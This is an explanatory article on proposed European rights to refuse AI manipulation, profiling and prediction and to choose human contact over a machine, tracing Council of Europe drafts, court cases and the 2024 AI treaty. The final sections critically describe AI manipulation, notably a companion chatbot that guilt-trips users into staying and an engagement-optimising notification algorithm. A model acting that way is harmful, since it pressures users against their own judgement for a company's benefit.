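# The right to refuse AI manipulation, profiling and prediction, and to choose a human over a machine

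## What the right says and where it comes from

The right to refuse AI manipulation, profiling and prediction, and the right to choose a human over a machine, are two linked proposals in European human rights policy. They appear in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), in which an ad hoc committee considered what a treaty on artificial intelligence might contain. The right to be excluded from manipulation, profiling and predictions covers someone who opens a news app and wants the same front page as every other reader, with nothing selected based on what she clicked last week. The right to human contact covers a care-home resident who wants a nurse to help with washing, although the home has bought a robot that can do the job.

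Neither right is law in the form the committee gave it, but present law covers parts of both. Under European Union (EU) data protection rules, for example, people can object to some uses of their data, and they can ask for a person to step in when a computer alone has made a decision that seriously affects them. These rules are of some use to the news reader today, but they help the resident less because her complaint is about who washes her, not about her data.

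### Who makes the rules

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and has more member states, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Russia was a member until 2022. The Council works mainly by drawing up treaties that states can join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private and family life. People who think a state has violated the Convention can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights. Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, covers personal data, and Convention 108+ is its modernised version. The EU passes laws that bind companies directly, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act.

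This difference matters to anyone hoping to use the 2020 proposals against a firm. Council of Europe instruments typically address states and affect companies only through national laws and remedies. Even if a treaty included the right to be excluded, the news reader could not sue the app's owner in Strasbourg, and could complain there only that her government had failed to protect her.

The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments and makes recommendations, while its Committee of Ministers represents the governments and makes the decisions. In September 2019 the ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which advised them in its study of 17 December 2020.

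### The right to be excluded

Both rights come at the end of a list under paragraph 104, which deals with human freedom and autonomy. According to the Council of Europe text, people should be able to "decide freely to be excluded from AI-enabled manipulation, individualised profiling and predictions", and this applies "also in case of non-personal data processing".

"Decide freely" leaves the choice to the person affected. "Freely" matters most when someone else has power over her, as an employer has over an employee. In a passage on privacy in the Council of Europe draft of November 2020, the committee had already observed that unequal power or information can undermine consent. The same reasoning applies when someone would lose her job for refusing.

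The words "excluded from" make this right stronger than two neighbouring rights in the list, which apply only to decisions. One is a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the other is a right to contest a decision and have a person review it. The news reader could use the right to be excluded without showing that the selection of headlines harmed her, or that anyone had decided anything about her. This helps her greatly, but it also makes the right hard to grant in full. A bank has to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and a borrower who could refuse every prediction would in effect be asking for an unassessed loan.

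In the study, the committee used "AI-enabled" for rule-based expert systems as well as machine learning, so an organisation could not avoid the right by running older software.

Paragraph 104 does not define the three things a person may refuse. Profiling is the automated processing of data to evaluate a person or predict things about them. A prediction is an estimate, often a score, of what a person is like or will do. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. The news app profiles its reader when it infers from her clicks that she worries about money, and it predicts when it scores the chance that she will open a story on mortgage rates. Putting that story at the top because she may find it useful is ordinary selection, but sending her alarming headlines at the hour when she finds it hardest to put the phone down could reasonably be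 called manipulation.

It is unclear whether "individualised" modifies "predictions" as well as "profiling". If it modifies only "profiling", a person could demand to be left out of forecasts about crowds or districts, and it is hard to see how anyone would comply. The narrower reading, which covers only individualised predictions, seems more workable, although the closing words on non-personal data support the broader one.

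Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as their account history. Non-personal data have no link to an identifiable person, such as statistics about a group or place. A street screen that changes its advertisement with the hour and the average income of the district may use only non-personal data and still influence people who walk past. The Council of Europe committee included such cases because Convention 108+ does not apply when no personal data have been processed. In the November draft, the committee had gone further and called the line between the two kinds of data increasingly blurred, because machine learning can infer sensitive facts about someone from anonymised data or from data about other people. But the corresponding duty in the final list requires manipulation, profiling and predictions to comply with Convention 108 only where they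 involve personal data, so it does not cover the street screen, even though the right does.

### Ban, opt-in or opt-out

A state could implement the right to be excluded in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act. Under a ban, nobody may run the system, even for users who want it. Under an opt-in, it runs only for people who have asked for it. Under an opt-out, it runs for everyone who has not refused.

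A right to decide to be excluded reads most naturally as an opt-out, since a person can only ask to leave something that already includes her. (Confusingly, the Council of Europe committee used "right to opt out" for the neighbouring right to have a person review a decision.) Elsewhere in the study, though, the committee preferred opt-in for potentially harmful systems. It accepted opt-out as a fallback, provided that it came with clear instructions and information about alternatives without AI. The committee was prepared to consider prohibition where both risk and uncertainty were high.

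A right to be excluded fits manipulation badly. Paragraph 104 itself starts from the position that AI systems should not, in general, manipulate people. If that is right, it is odd to make each person ask not to be manipulated. The right makes more sense for profiling, which some people want and others do not. People could also refuse only some profiling. Allen & Overy's *Council of Europe updates recommendation on profiling to align with Convention 108* describes a later recommendation under which online services that rely on consent should let people opt in or out and choose between purposes or degrees of profiling. A reader might then let a service profile her languages but not her politics.

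### The right to human contact

The other right would give people the opportunity "to choose to have contact with a human being rather than a robot", unless that opportunity is "excluded by competing legitimate overriding grounds". This choice is meaningful only if someone keeps a human available. A resident who would rather be washed by a robot than by a stranger could still choose the robot.

"Contact" concerns who deals with a person, not who makes decisions about her. A nurse who washes a resident satisfies the right even if software drew up the rota. A clerk who reads a computer's refusal aloud also provides contact, even if he has no power to change the outcome.

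The word "robot" in paragraph 104 is odd for a 2020 text, since few people would use it for a chatbot on a benefits helpline. The committee dealt with such systems in two other places in the study, which set out a right to refuse interaction with an AI system whenever it can adversely affect human dignity, and a right to a human being's assistance when an AI system is used to deal with people, particularly in public services. Together, the three provisions come close to a general right to reach a human being, though the sentence in paragraph 104 could mean much less on its own.

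The words about overriding grounds qualify only the right to human contact, but the right to be excluded is not absolute either. Under paragraph 96 of the Council of Europe study, states may make exceptions to new and existing rights alike if the exceptions have a legal basis, are necessary in a democratic society, and serve national security, public safety or another legitimate public interest. The wording about overriding grounds is looser. It does not mention the public interest, so a care home with one nurse on the night shift could at least try to cite the needs of her other patients. On paper, a request for a human is therefore easier to turn down than a refusal of profiling.

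### From the robot age to paragraph 104

Most of this language goes back to 2017. For a report on converging technologies, the Parliamentary Assembly commissioned a background study from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that researches the social effects of technology. The study, *Human rights in the robot age* (van Est and Gerritsen, 2017), proposed two "novel" human rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact. "Coached" referred to apps and wearable devices that steer people towards better habits. The study derived the first right from the old privacy right to be let alone, and the second from respect for family life, which includes forming relationships with other people.

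Van Est and Gerritsen argued for a right not to be measured because people no longer had ways to escape measurement. When Dutch consumers worried about shops tracking their phones over Wi-Fi, two members of the government answered that they could turn the phone off. In the United States, researchers had found that half of all adults were in police face-recognition databases. Van Est and Gerritsen argued that each such discovery set off a separate small debate, mostly settled in favour of national security or economic interests, so that privacy was lost a little at a time. They therefore wanted a right and not just better balancing. They modelled it on the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, which starts from the interests of the individual and allows the general interest to prevail only under strict conditions.

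To support a right to human contact, Van Est and Gerritsen drew on research into solitary confinement and on work suggesting that care robots cannot make up for missing human company. The research on solitary confinement is the weaker support, because isolation takes away nearly all company and a washing robot does not. It therefore doesn't show how much contact a machine can replace before harm sets in. Van Est and Gerritsen did not apply the right only to care, because they thought dehumanising practices might occur elsewhere too. They asked the Council of Europe to clarify in which contexts people have the right and how far it goes. In *Artificial Intelligence, what's New?*, Peters gives the institute's view that a care robot may help someone stay at home for longer, but that a person should still be able to discuss certain decisions with a doctor or nurse.

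The Assembly's rapporteur, the French parliamentarian Le Déaut (2017), adopted both proposals and much of the reasoning in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. He thought robots should do routine care jobs and people should keep the tasks that call for emotional or intimate involvement. He also saw benefits in care robots. Robots that help with dressing or bathing can make an old person more independent, and several studies of Paro, a soft robotic seal, seemed to show better mood and more conversation among care-home residents. Findings like these support a right to choose rather than a ban.

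As an example of influence, Le Déaut cited an experiment, made public in 2014, in which Facebook and academics at Cornell University tried to alter the emotions of almost 700,000 users through their news feeds without asking them. He also noted that data protection rules usually do not apply when nobody has identified the person, and that someone who objects to such an experiment may not know where to complain. The wording on non-personal data later addressed this gap.

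The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), adopted on 28 April as Recommendation 2102, calls in paragraph 9.4 for guidelines on recognising new rights, including the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking, and manipulation or influence by a "coach". It also mentions "contact with a human being rather than a robot", but only for the care and assistance of elderly and disabled people. The Assembly thus narrowed the Rathenau idea. The governments replied that October in the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They noted the proposals, pointed to the modernisation of Convention 108, and asked their human rights committee to bear the care question in mind when it turned to the rights of older people, but they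 created no new right.

The wording returned three years later, late in the Council of Europe's drafting. In the draft of 13 October 2020, the list on freedom and autonomy contains neither right, though the drafters wanted people to have recourse to a professional in public services such as justice, welfare and healthcare. The November draft has a right to human assistance in public services but still lacks the sentences on the two rights, which were added in the five weeks before the final version. The final version keeps the Assembly's phrase about a human being and a robot, but replaces the restriction to elderly and disabled people with a clause on overriding grounds. A right for care homes thus became a right for any service, subject to a general exception. The right to be excluded no longer mentions location tracking or coaches, and now includes predictions and non-personal data.

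The study went to the ministers in February 2021. Drafters then disagreed about what to do with these paragraphs. The ministers adopted the treaty that followed, the Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The treaty contains neither right in the 2020 wording.

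## Choosing a legal basis: existing human rights or a new right

Anyone who wants to turn the two proposals of 2020 into law must first choose a legal basis. One option is to argue that existing human rights already contain them, so that judges only have to apply the existing wording to new technology. The other is to write new rights and persuade governments to accept them. Existing rights come with courts and decades of case law, but their wording was not chosen with AI in mind. Drafters can choose the wording of a new right, but it binds nobody until states agree to it. In the 2020 study, the Council of Europe committee kept both options open. It said that existing human rights apply whatever the technology, and that a new legal response should fill the gaps in existing legislation.

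### Private life and personal autonomy

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the best existing basis for the right to be excluded. The European Court of Human Rights has treated Article 8 as protecting personal autonomy since *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002), a case about assisted dying. A state that interferes with private life must justify the interference. According to the draft handbook in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the [DRAFT] Handbook on human rights* (2025), a restriction needs a clear legal basis with safeguards, must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and must not discriminate.

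Governments have lost cases about AI and automated prediction under this test. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Court found a violation after Moscow police used facial recognition to locate a man who had protested peacefully and alone in the metro. In 2020, a district court in The Hague relied on Article 8 to set aside the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people as likely benefit cheats. That ruling protected everyone in the records, including people who would never have thought to object. Both courts found that the state had failed to justify what it did, and a narrower law with better safeguards might have passed. Neither held that a person may refuse profiling or prediction simply because she wants to. Under the right to be excluded, her refusal would not depend on the state's failure to justify its actions.

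Article 8 works against companies only through the state, which the Court can hold responsible for failing to protect people. Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of human rights. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a private employer had monitored an engineer's messages on a chat account and dismissed him, and the Romanian courts had sided with the employer. The Court ruled against Romania because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him beforehand or could have used milder measures. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of written contributions and presentations received from experts* (2024), the legal scholar Alberto Quintavalla observes that states and courts have only recently begun to apply indirect horizontal effect to AI and that its impact is still unknown.

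The news reader would therefore have to sue in her own country, lose, and then convince the Court that her government should have done more to protect her. Her case is much weaker than the engineer's, because he lost his job, whereas she saw headlines that software had picked for her and can delete the app. States also have wide discretion in how they protect people from one another, and a government with a working data protection law could plausibly argue that it had done enough.

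Article 8 gives weaker support to the right to human contact. It protects relationships with other people, but the Court limited that protection in *Botta v Italy* (1998). A disabled man complained that Italy had not made private beach operators install ramps and suitable toilets at a resort where he went on holiday. The Court found the social relations at stake too broad and indeterminate to have a direct link with his private life. A customer who demands a human on a company's helpline would face the same objection.

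*McDonald v United Kingdom* (2014) is a better precedent for the care-home resident who wants a nurse to wash her. A London council had paid for a carer to help a woman with limited mobility use the toilet at night, then decided to give her incontinence pads instead, which cost less. The Court accepted that this interfered with her private life. But it found a violation only for the first year or so, when the council was breaking domestic law by departing from its own assessment of her needs. For the period after the council revised the assessment, the Court allowed it to weigh her wishes against its budget. A court could therefore make an authority follow a care plan that provides for a nurse, but it would be unlikely to order a nurse if the plan provided for a robot, unless the robot did the job badly.

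### Freedom of thought

Manipulation seems to fit better under freedom of thought, which is protected together with conscience and religion by Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. Both allow states to limit how people manifest a religion or belief, but not the thoughts themselves. Article 18 also forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to hold a belief of her choice, and states cannot suspend it even in an emergency. This makes freedom of thought an attractive basis for a right against manipulation, because no one could override it by citing costs or public convenience.

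Courts have rarely had to interpret the right outside religion. *Larissis and Others v Greece* (1998) concerned air force officers convicted in Greece of trying to convert people to their church. The Court accepted the convictions where the targets were airmen under the officers' command, who might find it hard to walk away, but not where they were civilians. So a state may protect people from influence that exploits power over them. In *Sinan Işık v Turkey* (2010), the Court ruled against a box for religion on identity cards, because people should not have to reveal what they believe.

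These cases give only partial support to the two people in our examples. The officers were humans using their rank, and the identity card made its holder disclose something. A news app that infers from a reader's clicks that she worries about money doesn't make her disclose anything. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, tried to address this gap in a 2021 report to the General Assembly. He proposed that freedom of thought should include a freedom not to reveal one's thoughts and a freedom from their "impermissible alteration".

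The difficulty is deciding what counts as "impermissible". Freedom of thought has no exceptions, so if an alarming headline interfered with it, nothing could justify the interference, and the same would be true of a sermon or an election poster. Judges will therefore probably keep the right's scope narrow. A court could already act against a state that made a prisoner undergo a programme meant to change his beliefs. A claimant challenging a commercial news feed would again have to show that the state had failed to protect her, with much less case law to help her than under Article 8. She could also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee if her state accepts that procedure, but the Committee's findings do not bind states as a Strasbourg judgment does.

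### Dignity

Dignity is the most natural ground for a right to human contact, but lawyers disagree about whether dignity is itself a right. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021) records this dispute in the drafts and comments of experts who were turning the 2020 study into possible treaty articles. Some of them relied on the Strasbourg Court's statement that respect for human dignity and freedom is the very essence of the Convention. Russia's representative answered that the Court has never treated dignity as a right under the Convention, and uses it only to decide whether a state has violated some other right. Estonia's representative called dignity both a right in itself and the foundation of all other rights, and refused to weaken it to attract countries outside Europe.

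Russia's account is closer to how the Court works. In *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015), the Court held that a police officer who slaps someone in custody diminishes that person's dignity, but the violation it found was of Article 3, which bans degrading treatment. If a washing robot left a resident naked and stuck in a hoist for an hour, a court could treat this as degrading. But if the robot worked well, dignity alone would not entitle her to a nurse instead.

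One draft in the compilation went further and would have reserved for humans any task that risks violating dignity when an AI system performs it. An expert from the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, wanted to delete this because a task that puts human rights at risk is a problem whoever performs it. Luxembourg added that the sentence read as if humans were allowed to violate dignity. The objection is fair, since a rough nurse can humiliate a resident more than a gentle machine does. Drafters who want to justify a right to human contact therefore have to name something that a good machine cannot provide.

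### The drafts of March 2021

The experts in the sub-group on dignity, autonomy and freedoms, led by Belgium and Hungary, collected proposals between 10 and 24 March 2021. They discussed them in a 75-minute video call on 25 March and sent in written comments over the following days. The other participants came from governments and civil society, and included Canada, which is not a member of the Council. According to the minutes, members urged caution about new rights, since these might really be interpretations of existing ones.

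Belgium wrote the first version of both articles, and the Convention 108 expert revised them. In the Council of Europe compilation, the article on human contact entitled every individual to deal with a person for any task that an organisation had given to an AI system. It kept the 2020 study's exception for overriding grounds and added another for cases where "the nature of the service" rules out a human. An alternative version offered a choice of human contact only in the care and assistance of elderly and disabled people, which is what the Parliamentary Assembly had asked for in 2017.

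Estonia's representative could see no basis for a general right, and worried about the cost of running a human service alongside every automated one. She thought people could avoid a business whose system they disliked, and that a right to refuse AI made more sense against public authorities. But she called the care-only version "far better" because it was specific and workable. The Convention 108 expert wanted to delete that version because it repeated the general one, and Luxembourg doubted the sense of singling out two groups when others, such as children, might also need protection.

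The wording on overriding grounds drew criticism. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked whether the grounds should be "competing" or "overriding", since using both words seemed unnecessary. Canada said the wording had too many qualifiers and did not make clear who would judge whether a ground was "legitimate". Under the draft, a care home could have made that judgement itself, unless someone challenged it in court.

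The article on exclusion gave every individual a right "not to be subject to" AI-enabled manipulation, individualised profiling and predictions, and also a right to decide freely to be excluded from them. The first phrase suggests that a person is protected without doing anything, and the second that she has to refuse. Estonia proposed "to opt out of", which would have made clear that she has to refuse. It also asked whether the drafters meant to cover private companies such as Amazon and Facebook.

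Luxembourg asked whether people should have a right to a non-personalised version of Amazon or of their newspaper. For the newspaper the answer would be yes, because it can print one front page for everybody. It is less clear what would remain of Amazon without any prediction, since even a plain search ranks products by what buyers are likely to want. Luxembourg had a similar worry about a broader right to opt out of AI systems, citing a word processor's autocorrect. A treaty that defined AI broadly enough could require a version without it.

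Russia called the article excessive, arguing that Convention 108+ contains no right "not to be subject to" data processing and that its rule on automated decisions only requires someone to take the person's views into account. This is correct but incomplete, because Convention 108+ also lets people object to the processing of their data on grounds relating to their situation, unless the organisation shows legitimate grounds that override their interests. The Convention 108 expert had proposed extending this right to AI systems in general. Canada found that too broad as well. Estonia had warned that drafting treaty provisions was a job for specialists, and the expert's draft contained a stray "not" that reversed its intended meaning.

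Canada wanted the drafters to ask, for each item on the list, whether an existing right covers the case, then whether a law or policy could address it, and only then to consider a new right. On the right to be excluded, Canada suggested that states "may provide" for an opt-out in certain circumstances. A treaty with this wording would change nothing for the news reader, since a state could comply by doing nothing.

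In the main reply, ALLAI agreed that drafters should first translate existing rights for developers and users, many of whom seemed unaware that human rights affected their systems. But it thought translation would leave gaps. Some rights would need adjusting, for example to protect people's psychological integrity from profiling, or to cover tracking based on non-personal data. Where no right existed, ALLAI wanted new ones, including a right to autonomy, agency and oversight over AI that has a serious impact on people. For the most invasive systems, it wanted governments to consider first whether to allow them at all.

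ALLAI had the better argument on non-personal data, because the objectors mostly relied on treaties that apply only to data about identifiable people. Its case for a new right to autonomy was weaker, since Article 8 already covers autonomy and ALLAI did not explain what a court would do differently. Estonia offered a compromise that the other comments did not take up. Despite its objections, it suggested an article on personal autonomy "as developed from Article 8", which could include a right to decide freely whether to be subject to individualised profiling and recommender systems. The person would then control what information reaches her, which is very nearly the news reader's right.

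### From the final paper to the treaty

The committee finished in December 2021 with a paper called *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*. The paper kept the right to human contact as a right to choose interaction with a human in addition to or instead of an AI system, alongside a right to know when one is dealing with such a system. It dropped the general right to refuse profiling and prediction. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the treaty, the Framework Convention.

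Autonomy lost prominence during the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), Article 1 makes respect for human dignity and individual autonomy part of the treaty's purpose. In the final text, the purpose covers only human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Dignity and autonomy appear in the preamble, as a concern, and in Article 7.

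Article 7 obliges each state to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever people develop or use AI systems, but it lets the state choose the measures. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) comes closer to the 2020 wording because it interprets autonomy to include people's control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. A lawyer could quote this to support a right to refuse profiling, but explanatory reports guide interpretation and create no obligations.

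In 2020 the committee wanted people to be able to contest a decision made or informed by AI and have a person review it. Article 14 of the treaty, which covers remedies, requires states to ensure that people affected by systems that significantly affect human rights can get enough information to contest a decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. People must also be able to complain to an authority. Contesting the use of a system differs from refusing it, because it happens after the system has been used and someone else decides the outcome. The article requires remedies for human rights violations only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them.

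Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The Council of Europe gives human review before or after a decision as an example. States must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human, as appropriate for the context. This second duty is all that remains of the right to human contact. Under Article 15, the resident can at most expect to be told that the voice on the intercom is a machine, whereas in 2020 she could ask for a nurse.

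Article 3 lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government page on the treaty's status, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act and possibly other EU laws. A company in the EU that complies with those laws should therefore have little more to do to meet the treaty's requirements.

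The treaty has no legal force as of December 2026. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the threshold as five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU does not count as a member state. Even if four more states had ratified the day after that list, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

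The treaty could still influence existing rights, because the Strasbourg Court often consults other international agreements when it interprets the European Convention. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article, uses this possibility to support its argument that the treaty's principles on dignity and autonomy can guide how human rights standards develop. This route is slow, but a drafter who wants Article 8 of the European Convention to cover refusals of profiling could cite Article 7 of the treaty and its explanatory report as evidence that European governments accept the idea.

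### Geneva, Neuchâtel and the White House

Some voters have accepted a new right more readily than the Strasbourg experts did. In March 2021 the AI Transparency Institute, a participant in the sub-group, proposed that states write a right to "digital integrity" into their constitutions. Luxembourg doubted that most people would understand the term, and Estonia found it highly inappropriate to tell a country what to put in its constitution. In June 2023 voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added digital integrity to their constitution, with about 94 per cent in favour. More than nine in ten voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar guarantee in November 2024.

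Geneva's clause explains the term through examples, including protection against abusive processing of data about a person's digital life, security in digital space, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life. The first overlaps with the right to be excluded, but a person who simply dislikes profiling would still have to show abuse. The right to an offline life helps people whom the canton would otherwise force to use a website, but it doesn't guarantee them contact with a human, since the canton could offer a paper form instead.

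These clauses also have a narrow reach, because cantonal fundamental rights mainly bind the canton and its municipalities, while federal law governs relations between private parties. A Geneva resident can invoke digital integrity against the cantonal tax office but would have trouble using it against a news app. The Swiss clauses suggest that voters are not very worried by the vagueness that worried diplomats, but judges will have to define the right more precisely.

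In October 2022 the US White House published a policy document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with five principles. Under the last, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly fix problems. Whether opting out is appropriate depends on reasonable expectations in the context. This principle is close to the right to human contact, but applies to far more than care. The Blueprint was not binding, so people could not enforce it in court.

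In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to let people opt for a human alternative, where practicable, when the agencies used AI in decisions that affect people's rights. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this policy in January 2025. New instructions in April kept human review and appeals for high-impact uses but dropped the general option to choose a human from the start, which had been federal policy for about a year. A new president could not have removed that option so easily if Congress had put it in a statute.

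### The case for an emerging right

The international lawyer Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, sees the Blueprint's fifth principle as part of a wider trend. Rules in the EU, the Council of Europe and the African Union already give people some protection against fully automated decisions. Shany thinks the reasons behind these rules apply more widely. Someone who decides another person's fate stands above that person, so a machine that decides may seem to rank above a human being. People may also find a machine's lack of empathy and solidarity dehumanising, even when nobody is making a decision, such as when a robot provides care or a program teaches a child.

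Only the second reason applies well to a washing robot. The robot does not decide anything important about the resident, so it hardly ranks above her. But she misses company and sympathy, which answers the objection that a task is either harmful or not, whoever performs it. Washing can be harmless and still be one of the few times in the day when someone talks to her. A right to a human carer cannot guarantee that the carer will be kind, but it at least makes kindness possible.

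Shany also argues from the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. He suggests that knowing this might be meaningless if a person can do nothing about it. That goes a little too far, because someone who knows she is talking to a chatbot can be more careful about what she tells it, or end the conversation. The argument is much stronger for public services, where she cannot go elsewhere.

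Shany accepts that many people prefer machines, that not every preference deserves to become a right, and that human rights law should not cover trivial interactions such as film recommendations. He says a new right would need a moral case, a practical problem to solve and broad political support, which he accepts does not exist yet. The governments' work on AI and human rights supports his view that this backing is lacking. When they commented on the draft handbook in March 2025, Czechia pointed out that the part on education did not mention the risk of reduced human interaction. It suggested discussing whether to add this risk, while noting that automation might also give teachers more time for their pupils.

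### Whether new rights weaken old ones

Lawyers worried about an excess of human rights long before AI. In 1984, Philip Alston argued that the United Nations was proclaiming new rights too casually, which could devalue the rest. Two years later, the General Assembly adopted guidelines for new human rights treaties. Under these guidelines, a new right should be consistent with existing law, fundamental in character and precise enough to create workable obligations. It should also have a realistic means of enforcement and attract broad international support.

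Canada warned in 2021 that if drafters do not make clear whether a right is new or already exists, they may undermine the application of existing law. A government facing an Article 8 complaint about profiling could argue that Article 8 cannot cover profiling because states had needed a new treaty to deal with it. A new right can also set a lower standard than Article 8, as the 2020 wording on human contact does with its loose exception for overriding grounds.

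Drafters can reduce both dangers by stating that the new right leaves existing ones intact, as Article 21 of the Framework Convention does. Data protection is also a reassuring precedent. It grew out of privacy and is now listed separately in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, yet the Strasbourg Court has continued to develop its own case law on personal data under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

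Relying only on existing rights also has a drawback, which Quintavalla illustrates with the environment. The Council of Europe has no separate right to a healthy environment, so people who want to challenge pollution have to show that it harms their private life or some other recognised interest. The environment is then protected only as a means of protecting those interests. Claims to human contact face the same problem. As the London council case shows, a claimant who wants a carer has to base her case on privacy or domestic law, and the judges may never consider whether she should have human company.

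Under the 1986 guidelines, a general right to be excluded lacks precision, as the examples of Amazon and autocorrect show, and Article 8 and data protection law already cover much of it. Estonia's approach seems best for this right, which is to derive it from personal autonomy and let legislation say which services must offer a version without profiling. Human contact has a weaker basis in existing law, so a new right would add more. A general right to human contact would fail the guidelines because it lacks precision and support, but a right limited to personal care could pass, and perhaps so could one limited to public services that people cannot avoid. Governments would still have to pay for the staff to provide that contact.

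## Recognising manipulation, and deciding whether to ban it or let people refuse it

The Council of Europe's governments were worried about manipulation well before the committee proposed a right to be excluded from it. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms, warning that machine learning can influence emotions, thoughts and actions, sometimes subliminally. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* (2021) recounts that the ministers asked member states to hold public debates about where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins. They suggested that influence may be unacceptable if it is subliminal, exploits people's vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or makes their decisions less independent and authentic. The declaration is not binding, and a ban or a right to refuse would need a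 more precise test that could be applied to particular cases, since a great many ordinary advertisements exploit some cognitive bias.

### Hidden influence and open pressure

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out why she chose as she did. Rational persuasion instead gives her reasons to think about, and coercion leaves her only one sensible option. Both are open, so she knows what the other person wants. Lying is one kind of manipulation on this account, but a manipulator can also play on desires, emotions and mental shortcuts without saying anything false.

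Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by interfering with how they decide, whatever the result. Someone who secretly steers a friend towards healthier food still wrongs her in one respect, because she no longer understands why she eats as she does. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the manipulation.

The main objection is that a lot of manipulation is easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples of manipulation, and all three are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that has failed. This reply is not very convincing, because open guilt trips often work.

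Some other philosophers think that manipulation tricks people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt or fear. Others describe it as pressure that falls short of coercion. The first definition leaves out nagging, and the second leaves out misdirection. The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to combine them by arguing that a manipulator always induces a mistake, either by tricking someone or by pressuring her into acting against her better judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right if it picks out the forms worth regulating.

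Software raises a further problem because it may not intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different notifications and keeps those that make people stay longest. It could end up with messages that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account handles this case best. He thinks people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows her a good reason to do what they want. A company that runs such an algorithm on its users and checks only the results fits that description well.

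A regulator or judge could turn these accounts into four questions about a particular message:

- Does the person know who is trying to influence her, and how?
- Does the message give her reasons she can weigh, or does it work through a weakness such as guilt, fear or tiredness?
- Does the sender make it unpleasant for her to say no?
- Did the sender care whether the method helps her decide well, or only whether it works?

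One sign of manipulation is not enough to prove it. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, work through fear, but smokers know who put them there and why, and the fear matches the danger.

### A reminder, a political message and a goodbye

A reminder from a dentist's app is harmless on all four counts. The patient knows who sent it and presumably wants to keep her appointment. Uber's reminders are harder to judge. According to Susser and colleagues, the company told drivers who were trying to leave the app how close they were to an earnings goal. The figure may well have been accurate, and a driver could ignore it. But the timing exploited drivers' wish to finish what they had started, and the reminders served Uber's need to keep cars on the road. Susser and colleagues hesitate to call all such practices manipulation because many workers probably see through them.

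Suppose a political party tells people who live near a hospital that its opponents plan to close it. If the claim is true, this is persuasion even though it is targeted, because living near the hospital is a good reason to be told. Now suppose the party uses profiles to find anxious voters and sends them a version with sirens and an empty ward at night. They know that the party wants their votes, but not that it chose the sirens because they are anxious, so they cannot allow for this when they decide. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosopher Radim Bělohrad in treating a hidden intention to influence as the mark of manipulation. Read strictly, that test might not cover the party's message, because everyone knows what a campaign advertisement is for, so it is safer to consider the method as well as the aim.

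The companion chatbot is the opposite case. When its user types goodbye, it replies that it will be lonely and asks why she is leaving so soon. She can see the plea, so the influence is not hidden, although the company's interest in keeping her online stays in the background. Pressure describes the case much better, because the chatbot makes leaving feel unkind. The plea also induces guilt that is probably misplaced, and if the company kept this farewell because it delayed users longest, the company was careless about their reasons. A law that covered only hidden influence would miss one of the clearest examples of manipulation by a machine.

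### The trouble with opting out

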